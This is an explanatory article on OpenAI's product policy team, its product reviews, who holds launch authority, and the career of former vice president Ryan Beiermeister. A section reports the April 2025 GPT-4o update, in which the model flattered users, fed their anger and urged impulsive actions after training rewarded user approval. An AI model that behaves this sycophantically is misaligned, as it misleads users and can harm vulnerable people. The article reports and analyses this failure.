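# OpenAI's product policy team and Ryan Beiermeister's tenure leading it

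## What does OpenAI's product policy team do?

Ryan Beiermeister was vice president of product policy at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until it fired her in early January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would have let adults have sexually explicit text conversations with ChatGPT, and her dismissal drew outside attention to the team she had led. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

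A technology company's product policy team writes the rules for using its products and advises the teams that build them about the risks. At OpenAI, the team decides, for instance, whether an employer may let a chatbot reject job applicants, or what should happen to an account that keeps asking for malware. It also tells engineers before a launch how people might abuse the product.

### From social networks to OpenAI

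The job developed at social networks, which had to decide what users could post. Dave Willner moved from that work to OpenAI. According to Stanford's biographical page *Dave Willner*, he started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote the company's first systematic content policies. He later built the community policy team at Airbnb. After leaving in 2021, he worked for OpenAI, first as a consultant and then as its first head of trust and safety, the industry's term for the broader work of preventing abuse on a platform.

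Written rules give staff grounds for saying no. Brian Fuller, a product policy leader at OpenAI who had worked at Meta for twelve years, gave an example in an interview with the lawyer Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Fuller, 2025). He recalled that Meta salespeople had asked him to take down posts that criticised an advertiser's products. He refused because the rules did not depend on how much a client spent.

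Rules for uploaded photographs work badly for AI, as Fuller found when Meta asked him to write the policies for an image generator. Meta's existing nudity rules were intricate, covering clothing, pose and camera position. He replaced them with a short rule that banned genitals and, on women, visible nipples. Within a week the model was producing photorealistic naked people who lacked those body parts, because a model, unlike a camera, isn't limited to real human anatomy. Fuller concluded that whoever writes the rules has to work alongside the people who know how the model behaves.

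OpenAI's usage rules are older than ChatGPT. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not use its models to build tweet and Instagram generators. OpenAI then vetted developers' applications. In October 2022 it let developers go ahead without waiting for approval, and on 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications, using automated and manual monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out later that month. Without an approval step, OpenAI had to rely more on its written rules and monitoring.

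Willner's team did most of that work itself. OpenAI's *Operations Program Manager, Trust & Safety*, a job posting from around the time of ChatGPT's launch, placed the team inside Applied AI, the division that commercialised the company's technology. Its mission was to define acceptable uses, build systems to detect and respond to unsafe ones, and expand the range of uses OpenAI could safely allow. The same team therefore wrote the rules and enforced them. After a 2023 podcast with Willner and a colleague, Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* described work ranging from large questions about controlling AI to keeping the image generator DALL-E from drawing genitals on the day it launched.

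Willner left in July 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reported that he cited the job's pressure on his family life, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, would manage the team in the interim. OpenAI did not name a permanent successor, and that December The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* reported that the company appeared to have quietly given up its search after several months. According to The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), three groups replaced the team: Safety Systems, which would work on deploying advanced models safely; Superalignment, which would work on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence; and Preparedness, which would work on safety assessments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath the products.

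None of those three descriptions covers writing rules for users, but OpenAI still issued revised usage policies on 10 January 2024. Five days later, OpenAI (2024) described its plans for that year's elections as joint work by its safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy teams, which suggests that several groups now shared the old trust and safety duties.

OpenAI was probably hiring for a product policy team by August 2024. Its *Product Policy Manager* job posting is dated 13 August without a year, but it mentions the GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, and not Sora, the video generator that OpenAI released in December 2024. The team was still new in January 2025, when OpenAI advertised for someone to join as "an early member" (*Product Policy Manager*, 2025).

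### The charter

The product policy team is responsible for the "development, implementation, enforcement, and communication of ..." of OpenAI's services, according to a 2025 job advertisement by the company. OpenAI repeats this description almost word for word in other postings, including *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships* from 2026.

Product policy does only part of the enforcement work. It decides what counts as a breach and what should follow from it, and other people build the detectors and review the cases. The new hire in the 2025 posting would supply implementation standards and enforcement protocols that partner teams can use when they build their own systems. A separate operations group does much of the daily work. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* describes that group's task as turning "policy intent" into review standards, escalation paths and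 guardrails on automation. The January 2025 posting was for design work on the system of penalties for users who break the rules.

The list of products in the charter has changed a little. The 2025 postings name ChatGPT, GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users build), the GPT Store where users find them, Sora, and the API, through which developers put OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Product Policy*, which ran until May 2026, still lists Sora. OpenAI's *Product Policy* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, drops Sora and adds Codex, the company's coding agent.

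OpenAI's hiring fits the same pattern, and much of the work it advertised would have been unfamiliar to a content moderator in 2010. In 2025 it advertised for people to work on penalties and, in a separate posting, on privacy and data rights. In 2026 it sought a youth policy manager, a manager for outside advisory councils, and experts in biology and computer security. The *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* role requires someone who can distinguish defensive security research from attack and turn that judgement into product requirements, launch guidance and enforcement standards.

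### Where the team sits

Fuller said in July 2025 that product policy was part of OpenAI's strategy organisation. He said the team advises those building products on safety, integrity, policy and sometimes legal concerns, and is responsible for all the rules on what users may do. To advise on a planned product, his colleagues gather people from across the company to list what could go wrong and propose fixes, which OpenAI calls mitigations.

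Fuller said the main influences on the team's decisions are the company's long-term business goals and what regulators and lawmakers are doing. The team also considers privacy and how strict monitoring should be. For ChatGPT, he said, the long-term business goal was to attract more users and make the product more useful to them. Growth is therefore part of a product policy manager's job, and people inside the team as well as outside it have to weigh objections to a product against it. Fuller was an enthusiastic OpenAI employee at the time, but he had little reason to overstate the role of commercial goals in the job.

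The team is easily confused with three others at OpenAI. One is Global Affairs, which handles public policy, meaning the company's dealings with governments. OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda under the Global Affairs heading in June, with positions on frontier safety, young people, the workforce, deepfakes and energy. Fuller and his product policy colleagues also follow the news from Brussels and Washington closely, but they do so to advise on products.

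The legal department is separate too, although Fuller has a law degree and recommends one. OpenAI states in its usage policies that they do not replace legal requirements. Some of the rules are stricter than the law. For example, they forbid academic dishonesty, although having ChatGPT write a school essay is rarely a crime.

The boundary between product policy and safety research is harder to see, and two job postings on biological risk show it best. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* is for a specialist in chemical and biological risk within Safety Systems, the research and engineering organisation that builds and tests model safeguards. That person works out how a model should respond to a question about pathogens, and classifies risks for use in training data and evaluations. OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* is for a specialist who considers who is asking, what institution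 they belong to, and how their account has been used over time. This person writes the criteria for access to more capable biological tools and the steps for handling a suspicious account. The posting lists Safety Systems and Preparedness as partners.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, described the company's organisation similarly when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he listed the safety groups as safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and teams that investigate misuse, but did not include product policy. Product policy may have become more separate from the safety teams since then. In July 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* relayed a report that the safety teams would now answer to an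 executive in charge of both research and safety.

### Three documents

OpenAI publishes three sets of rules that outsiders often run together. Only one of them belongs to product policy.

The usage policies set out what people may not do with OpenAI's services. The version in force since 20 November 2026 bans automating high-stakes actions in employment, housing, credit and several other areas without human review. For example, an employer may not let a model reject job applicants with no person checking. An employer who does so risks losing access, even if the model behaved well.

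The Model Spec sets out how the models should behave, whoever is using them. It is where OpenAI would settle how ChatGPT should answer a stranger's question about pathogen research when the same facts could help a student or a poisoner. Kolter testified that the model policy team was responsible for the document. It also partly covers sexual content, and Gizmodo traced the idea of adult mode to a 2024 version that hinted at allowing such material. To permit erotica, OpenAI would therefore have to change its rules for users and also decide what the model should write, and for whom.

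OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to assess severe risks from its most capable models and decide what safeguards they require. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the rating required stronger safeguards.

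A risk covered by OpenAI's safety framework can later fall to its usage policies. Until April 2025, OpenAI tested models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, a risk that includes swinging elections and producing effective propaganda. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop these tests and handle the risk by other means. The usage policies forbid political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and manipulation. Unlike tests before release, these bans depend on OpenAI noticing violations after people have started using the model.

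## How does the team review a product, and who has the final say?

The usage policies apply once people are using a product, but the product policy team also reviews products earlier, while they are still ideas and easy to change. Brian Fuller described this review step by step in *Values in AI* (Frazier and Fuller, 2025), an interview recorded in late July 2025.

### From a sketch to a launch

A team that wants to build a product first outlines its expected features and makes mockups of how it should look. It passes these to the product policy team, which brings in people from across the company for one or more long brainstorming sessions to think of outcomes OpenAI would want to avoid. They enter these risks in a large matrix and propose ways to eliminate or greatly reduce each one.

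Suppose a team wants ChatGPT to remember earlier conversations. Someone might point out that ChatGPT could bring up a user's miscarriage months later, while she is shopping for a friend's baby shower. OpenAI could keep health information out of the memory, but that would make the feature less useful to someone managing diabetes. It could also let users delete what ChatGPT has stored, but that would help only the users who find the option.

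Fuller said that everyone involved, including the people building the product, has to agree on the mitigations. The mitigations also have to fit the builders' vision for the product, and OpenAI needs the resources to carry them out. The builders can therefore object to a mitigation on the grounds that it would spoil the product or take too many engineers. Fuller mentioned no such conditions for the brainstorming, so apparently anyone in the room can add a risk to the matrix.

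Once the mitigations are in place, OpenAI tests them. If one fails, the team rolls it back, changes it and tries again. Fuller did not say who runs the tests. He joked that putting him in front of lines of code would help nobody, so product policy presumably relies on engineers for this step.

Fuller described no step at which OpenAI decides not to build the product. The review begins with something a team wants to make, and every mitigation has to fit that team's vision. This works for a risk that a filter can reduce, but less well for the objection that OpenAI shouldn't offer the product at all, because dropping the product can't fit the team's vision. A reviewer can raise that objection during the brainstorming, but someone outside the review would have to act on it.

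Fuller said he had "never seen this process not work as it's supposed to", because the people running the tests understood the consequences of failure. Frazier then asked whether employees could speak up if they thought a mitigation would not work. Fuller answered that the process was working well and that he had never seen anyone rig a test or a mitigation. In his view, someone who wanted to rig one would probably design the test so that it could only come out one way and then point to the result, rather than fake the data.

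He was still working at Meta about two years before the interview, so he had seen at most about two years of OpenAI's launches. He also did not discuss what happens if nobody thinks of a risk during the brainstorming. OpenAI then has no mitigation or test for that risk, so a harmful product can pass even honest testing.

A varied group of reviewers should miss fewer risks, and Fuller wanted them to disagree. He imagined a society where police follow people everywhere, even into public toilet stalls, so that everyone is safe but nobody has any privacy. If the police could never enter a home or read an email, people would have more privacy and less safety. He thought a company needs both people who favor privacy and people who favor safety to reach a reasonable answer, for instance on how closely to monitor what users ask a model and when to warn them before penalizing them.

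Most of the people who assess a product's risks work for OpenAI, which wants to sell it. Fuller said the company could also call on a small group of external policy advisers and on outside red teamers, who attack a product to find its weaknesses. He said the group is kept small because anyone OpenAI consulted often would rightly expect pay, and at that point it is easier to hire them.

### Writing a rule that works

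Many mitigations are rules for the model, and a model can follow a rule exactly and still produce what the rule was meant to prevent. At Meta, Fuller wrote a rule to prevent pictures of naked people, but it banned only a list of body parts, so an image generator made naked people without genitals or nipples. A test that looked only for the banned parts would have passed all of those images.

At the time, Meta also had no age gate to make the model behave differently for users under 18, so Fuller had to write one rule for everybody. He told Frazier that he personally thought adults should be able to view legal nudity and that people reasonably did not want young teenagers to see it, but no single rule could satisfy both views.

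Fuller stopped writing the rules alone and set up a joint system at Meta with Creighton Davis from the legal team and Chloé Bakalar from the engineering organisation. He said the three reached better outcomes than he could have alone. Bakalar has since moved to OpenAI too, and IE Insights' *Who Decides AI's Values?* identifies her as one of the company's ethicists. OpenAI's cross-company brainstorming is based on the same idea, but it also means that the product policy team seldom decides anything alone.

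### Who decides what

Product policy has the most control over the usage policies. Fuller said that his team owns all the rules on user behaviour. In February 2025, however, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary safety commitments for the Paris AI summit that its "platform safety teams" define the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and act against violations. OpenAI may have used that phrase loosely to include product policy, or several teams may have shared the work. Fuller spoke later and his account matches the company's job postings, so his team very probably writes the rules.

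Neither Fuller nor the Paris update identified who approves a new version of the policies. Judging by how companies usually work, the team that owns the policies probably settles small changes of wording and sends large changes, such as allowing political campaigning, to an executive. In the version in force since November 2026, OpenAI reserves the right to exempt particular partners from some restrictions after considering the partner, the planned use and the safeguards, but it does not name the people who grant the exemptions.

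Control over the Model Spec is more widely shared. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the document or propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. The model policy team, which is responsible for the document, presumably manages the process. OpenAI lists "policy" among the functions that weigh in, which probably includes product policy. Fuller's colleagues can therefore argue for changes to what ChatGPT should write, but they can't make those changes by themselves.

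Even an approved change may take time to reach users, because OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and training can lag behind the written description.

The company has published much more precise rules for launches that could cause severe harm. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If they find the model capable enough to need special safeguards, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the measures against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The framework does not assign the reports to a named team, but Safety Systems probably does much of the work.

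Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest better ones or a more limited release. It cannot stop a launch. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states in the framework that its leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who often recommends against launches depends on those leaders for reappointment.

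Under these rules, only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it can reverse a decision or order a different course if necessary. In September 2024, the board's Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can review launch decisions and require reports from the company's leaders.

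The April 2025 framework lists no role for the head of applications, a post OpenAI created later that year and gave to Fidji Simo, who was to run the product business under the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman could have designated Simo to make a launch decision under the framework, and Simo would have been the natural person to settle a dispute between product policy and a team building an ordinary ChatGPT feature. Both points are inferences from Simo's job, since OpenAI's published rules do not cover such disputes.

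Most disputes over ordinary features fall outside the framework, which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that can improve itself. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework does not track flattery or sexually explicit conversation, the subject of the later argument over adult mode.

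OpenAI's newer rules have not filled this gap. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model to the list of risks, but it too is about severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. For launch decisions, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*. The newer framework also lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief security and compliance officers, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The head of product policy is not on the list, which suggests that OpenAI did not regard the team as central to governing severe risks.

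The 2025 decision rules may not last much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September, when it published its assessment of Astra.

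The table shows who decides what, as of the 2025 and 2026 documents, and separates what OpenAI or its staff have stated from what is only likely.

| Decision | Who makes it | Product policy's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the usage policies | Product policy | Owns the rules | Stated; who gives final approval is unknown |
| Change the Model Spec | A group from many departments | Can propose changes and probably has a say in approving them | Process stated; the team's say in approval inferred |
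| Agree on mitigations for a new product | Everyone in the review, including the builders | Organises the review and advises | Stated |
| Launch a model that could cause severe harm | The chief executive or a designee | None listed | Stated |
| Launch an ordinary feature | Probably the head of applications or the chief executive | Advises | Decision-maker inferred |
| Reverse a decision on severe risk | The board | None listed | Stated |

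### The update that flattered users

An ordinary model update in April 2025 showed how OpenAI made a decision that these rules hardly covered. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency to please that researchers call sycophancy.

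A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its models. The model writes answers to sample requests, OpenAI scores them using several signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

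Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do and bad answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and examining their ratings and how they used it.

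Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. No launch test measured it either. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, including emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks.

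OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the update despite the testers' unease. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. The company launched it because of those users' response, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

The A/B test was weak evidence on this question. If people reward flattery when they rate answers, their ratings can push a model towards flattery in training and then make the flattering model look better in a trial. Agreement between the two results is weak confirmation, because the same preference lies behind both. The testers had less data, but they were judging the model's manner, which the ratings could not reliably measure.

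By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to change its launch process. It would treat behaviour problems, including invented facts, deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement if necessary, even when an A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

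None of the written rules prevented the launch. The usage policies did not apply, because the users had done nothing wrong. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for this. The *Preparedness Framework* covers a small update only if the model's capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly, so the Safety Advisory Group probably had no formal role. That left the decision to whoever was responsible for releasing ChatGPT updates. In its account, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, and did not name product policy or any other team.

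Product policy may never have reviewed the update. When Frazier asked Fuller how closely his team worked with developers from the start of a model's training to its release, Fuller described how a team proposes a new product. An update to an existing model does not begin with sketches of features, so it may have gone through only the model checks.

Frazier also asked Fuller directly who was at fault, from a product policy perspective. Fuller said that affirming what people say helps them feel understood, but accepted that a model can go too far. He said everyone had started working on a solution as soon as the company became aware of the problem. He didn't identify a step that had failed, and later in the conversation he said he had never seen the review process fail.

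Fuller's two answers are consistent if his team's review did not cover the update, but then the process he praised leaves out some of the changes that affect ChatGPT's users most. If the review did cover the update, the process had failed three months before he spoke.

### Owning, advising and blocking

The product policy team owns OpenAI's usage policies, so it can write a rule and decide what counts as breaking it. On a new product, the team is an adviser. It can identify a risk and propose a mitigation, but other people have to agree before OpenAI adopts it. The team can therefore have a lot of influence over a launch, but it can't block one over the builders' objections.

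The chief executive can block a launch, and so can the board in cases of severe risk. Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour. Fuller did not claim that the product policy team can block a launch, and OpenAI's frameworks do not give it that power.

The team may still be able to delay a launch. If everyone has to agree on the mitigations, a product policy manager can withhold agreement until the builders compromise or take the dispute to an executive. Owning the usage policies gives the team another way to apply pressure. The current policies forbid using OpenAI's services for real-money gambling, for example, so a group building a betting assistant would need product policy to change the rule. But an executive with authority over the policies could order the change. To stop a launch entirely, a product policy manager has to persuade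 an executive.

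## Who is Ryan Beiermeister?

As vice president of product policy, Beiermeister was well placed to take her team's objections to OpenAI's executives. She had won debating prizes at university and then spent more than a decade building software products. Dave Willner and Brian Fuller, by contrast, had written content rules for social networks before joining OpenAI.

### Debate at Northwestern

Beiermeister attended the Kinkaid School in Houston and then Northwestern University, where she studied political science and competed in policy debate. Teams of two argue both sides of a single topic over a whole season. The 2011–12 topic was whether the United States should help countries affected by the Arab Spring build democracies. According to Hargadon's *Pointed Words*, a profile of the Northwestern team in the university's magazine, a tournament could involve 13 two-hour debates over three days.

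Beiermeister and her partner, Layne Kirshon, had the best record in the country that season, her last. According to Northwestern University's *Second Place for Northwestern Debate Society* (2012), they won all eight preliminary debates at the National Debate Tournament, losing only two of the judges' 24 votes. They reached the final but lost to Georgetown, three votes to two. Beiermeister won the prize for best individual speaker, and The Daily Northwestern's *NU debate team takes second at National Debate Tournament* (2012) reported that she was one of only four women ever to win it. She told the paper it was sad to have finished "one ballot away from a perfect season".

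Founders Fund, the venture capital firm where she now works, calls her "a champion policy debater" in its biography of her. She and Kirshon were the top-ranked pair in the country but did not win the national championship.

Debating was good preparation for reviewing products. To argue for a safeguard, a product policy manager has to understand why the builders want the feature and how people might abuse it. Daniel Fitzmier, Northwestern's debate coach, told Hargadon that the best debaters understand that "it's about the argument and not about the opponent". Beiermeister said Fitzmier had influenced her more than anyone except her parents, because he had taught her to work hard. She also enjoyed beating an opponent in front of an audience. Unlike a debate judge, however, an OpenAI executive has a stake in which side wins, because executives also have to think about growth.

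### Building Gotham at Palantir

Beiermeister spent seven years at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, according to her LinkedIn profile (TechSpot, 2026). She probably started there soon after graduating from Northwestern in 2012. Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, a speaker biography for a startup conference in Helsinki, credits her with fourteen years of building products, which would go back to 2012 if counted from her dismissal in January 2026.

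At Palantir, she first worked as a deployment strategist, applying the company's software to customers' problems, and in product marketing. She then became product manager of Gotham, Palantir's main platform for military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Around 2019, four years into that job, she explained the software in an interview with Gourley in *The Titan Release of Palantir Gotham*.

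An agency often keeps its records in separate databases, with bank transactions in one and border crossings in another. Gotham combines these databases and turns their rows and columns into a model of people, places and things, which Palantir calls an ontology. An analyst investigating someone for fraud can open a single page and see that person's last flagged payment or a suspicious trip abroad. Palantir had also built a way to search outside databases without first copying their contents into Gotham.

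Beiermeister's list of users included counterterrorism units, financial regulators and charities that help police find missing children. Palantir was supplying the US Army with thousands of ruggedised laptops running Gotham so soldiers could share maps and check threats in the field. After Hurricane Harvey hit her home city of Houston in 2017, Palantir engineers worked with volunteers from the disaster relief group Team Rubicon, combining weather, location and vulnerability data to help rescue more than 70 people.

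As product manager, Beiermeister led the engineers, designers and planners who decided what Gotham should do next and built it. Her team's Titan release added four tools, including Ava, which used AI to find connections in an agency's data and alert analysts. She told Gourley that analysts spent 80 per cent of their time searching for data and processing it by hand, and that AI should take over the routine work so they could concentrate on interpreting what they found. She also said that an algorithm was only as good as its data and that there was "no replacement for human judgement".

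OpenAI's rule requiring human review of high-stakes decisions rests on the same idea, but such review is only a partial safeguard. Beiermeister said Ava could follow patterns across millions of data points, far more than people could track alone. An analyst can dismiss a false alert from such a system but has little chance of noticing a connection it missed. Beiermeister was promoting a new release and did not discuss this problem.

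The job also overlapped with product policy on access and monitoring. Gotham has detailed controls over who can see which records, and an audit function for checking how people use it. A product manager has to make those controls strict enough to protect sensitive information without making the software useless to investigators. OpenAI faces a similar choice when it decides which institutions may use its more capable biological tools and how closely to monitor their accounts.

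Palantir knew its customers much better than OpenAI does, though. Beiermeister mentioned colleagues who had just spent four weeks on a military base abroad, working beside the people using Gotham. OpenAI can't send an engineer to sit with each of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, so it has to write general rules and look for signs that someone is breaking them.

In the interview, Beiermeister talked about access controls, transparency and customers' ownership of their data. Gourley did not ask her whether Palantir would forbid any uses of Gotham, and she did not raise the subject, although deciding which uses to forbid is a large part of product policy.

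### Elections, health and young people at Meta

Beiermeister next became a product director at Meta. Her biographies give no dates for the job, but if she spent fourteen years building products, including seven at Palantir and about two at OpenAI, she was at Meta for roughly five years, from about 2019 to 2024.

In its biography of her, Founders Fund writes that she led teams there working on election integrity and "social issue" products, while Slush's biography lists election integrity, public health and youth safety. These descriptions probably refer to the same job, since public health and youth safety could both count as social issues.

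Election integrity work aims to protect voters from deception and help them find accurate information. Meta (2022) announced some features of this kind before that year's US midterm elections. On National Voter Registration Day, the company put notifications at the top of people's Facebook feeds that directed them to outside sources, such as their state's election website. It also offered Instagram stickers in English and Spanish with messages such as "Register to Vote", and people who tapped one reached voting information for their state. Meta did not name the staff responsible, so Beiermeister may not have worked on these features.

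Fuller was also at Meta in those years, but he worked on content rules, which moderators use to decide which posts to remove. A notification about voter registration reaches millions of people who have broken no rule, and it can help them even if moderators miss a false post about polling dates. Product staff have to decide who should see it and how often, because people ignore messages that appear too frequently.

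Beiermeister's experience managing products would have helped her with the practical side of OpenAI's reviews, where she had to get the builders to agree. Someone who has managed engineers can judge whether a safeguard would take a week or half a year, and can suggest a quicker one if the builders object. Beiermeister opposed adult mode, even though the same experience might make a reviewer too sympathetic to the builders.

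Youth safety was the part of her work at Meta most relevant to that dispute, because adult mode would depend on OpenAI keeping users under 18 out of sexual conversations. Slush does not name the youth safety products she led or describe what they achieved.

### Two years at OpenAI

Her published biographies do not give the month she joined OpenAI or her first title there. She worked there for about two years, which suggests she joined around the first half of 2024, after OpenAI had split up Willner's team. The product policy team was still new in January 2025, so she probably hired many of its staff. It is unclear whether OpenAI recruited her to start the team or promoted her to lead it.

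Her new biographies describe this job in different terms. Founders Fund calls her a vice president who was "leading AI safety work". Slush gives her full title, vice president of product policy, and says she led "the policies and enforcement systems governing responsible AI use & safety".

Someone who read only the Founders Fund biography could easily think Beiermeister had run OpenAI's safety research. At an AI company, "AI safety" often means research into controlling models or testing them for dangerous abilities, which other groups at OpenAI do. Stopping people from using ChatGPT to commit fraud or write malware is also safety work, in the sense used in Willner's old title. News coverage of Beiermeister's dismissal could give the same wrong impression, as when Gizmodo called her a "safety executive".

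The conference biography is closer to the job OpenAI describes in its job postings, although "enforcement systems" may slightly overstate Beiermeister's role, since other teams build the detectors and handle much of the daily work. She may have had some authority over those teams as a vice president, but OpenAI describes them in the postings as her team's partners.

Beiermeister also created a peer mentoring group for women at OpenAI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo. The group drew attention after OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, but neither Gizmodo nor TechSpot reported a connection between the two.

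Much less is known about her own views on AI safety and content rules. Fuller explained the team's reviews in public, and Beiermeister's most detailed known remarks on AI are about Gotham, which is software for trained analysts. She made them several years before she joined OpenAI, and they offer little guide to what she thought a chatbot should say to the public. Even her opposition to adult mode became known through anonymous sources who spoke to the Journal.

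### Founders Fund

Beiermeister reappeared in public with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in *Mafia the Game*, a video series that Founders Fund released in June 2026. To Vima reported that each joked about suspecting the other if they were "killed" in the game. Dotan (2026) reported in *Founders Fund's New Media Play* that the firm had filmed the series a few months earlier, so the two probably played together soon after OpenAI fired her.

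Her new job as a partner at Founders Fund became public in July 2026. The firm's best-known partner is Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir. According to Slush, she invests in young companies working on AI infrastructure and agents, defence, energy and biotechnology. Her experience with Gotham is relevant to the defence companies, and her work at OpenAI should help her judge how customers might misuse an AI agent.

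Founders Fund is also an investor in OpenAI, as Dotan noted. Venture capital partners usually receive a share of the profits from successful investments, although a new partner may have no share in earlier ones. Beiermeister could therefore profit if OpenAI does well, depending on her terms.

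## Which rules and safeguards changed while she led the team?

OpenAI revised its usage policies twice during Beiermeister's two years there and added a series of new safeguards, most of them in 2025. Because the product policy team is responsible for the usage policies, she very likely oversaw the larger revision, in October 2025. No published source credits her personally with any of these changes, and people from other teams announced several of them.

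### The rules she inherited

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024, probably shortly before she arrived. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes three lists of prohibitions. The first applied to everyone, and the others applied to developers building on the API and people publishing GPTs in the GPT Store.

An ordinary ChatGPT user therefore had few rules to learn. OpenAI wrote that people should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit" if they obeyed the law and harmed nobody, according to a copy kept by the AI site WiredWhite. Developers had more rules to follow, including bans on acting for a user without authorisation and on aiming a tool at children under 13. GPT builders could not put profanity in a GPT's name.

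The January 2024 revision also removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, as Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that month, but it still barred users from developing weapons.

OpenAI's next revision, on 29 January 2025, was smaller. In a one-line changelog entry, OpenAI described it as a clarification of "prohibitions under applicable laws". The first bans in the European Union's AI Act took effect four days later. The Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's later text contains the same ban and exception, so the company probably made the January change to match the Act.

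### One set of rules for every product

The revision that took effect on 29 October 2025 merged the separate lists of rules into one. OpenAI had put the new text online by 3 October. In the changelog, the company wrote only that the rules now reflected "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services", but the merger also changed what several rules covered.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), a legal article on whether AI companies can enforce their terms, quotes many of the older rules. The table compares some of those rules, and one that Bai quoted, with the October text.

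| Subject | From January 2024 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | No "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice without review by a qualified professional"; AI use must be disclosed | No "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" |
| Imitating people | No impersonation "without consent or legal right" | No impersonation; no use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
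| Politics | No campaigning or lobbying, including material aimed at "specific demographics" | No campaigning, lobbying, "foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" |
| Children | No tools that "target users under 13 years of age" | Eight separate bans protecting everyone under 18 |
| Companionship | No GPTs for "fostering romantic companionship" | No equivalent |

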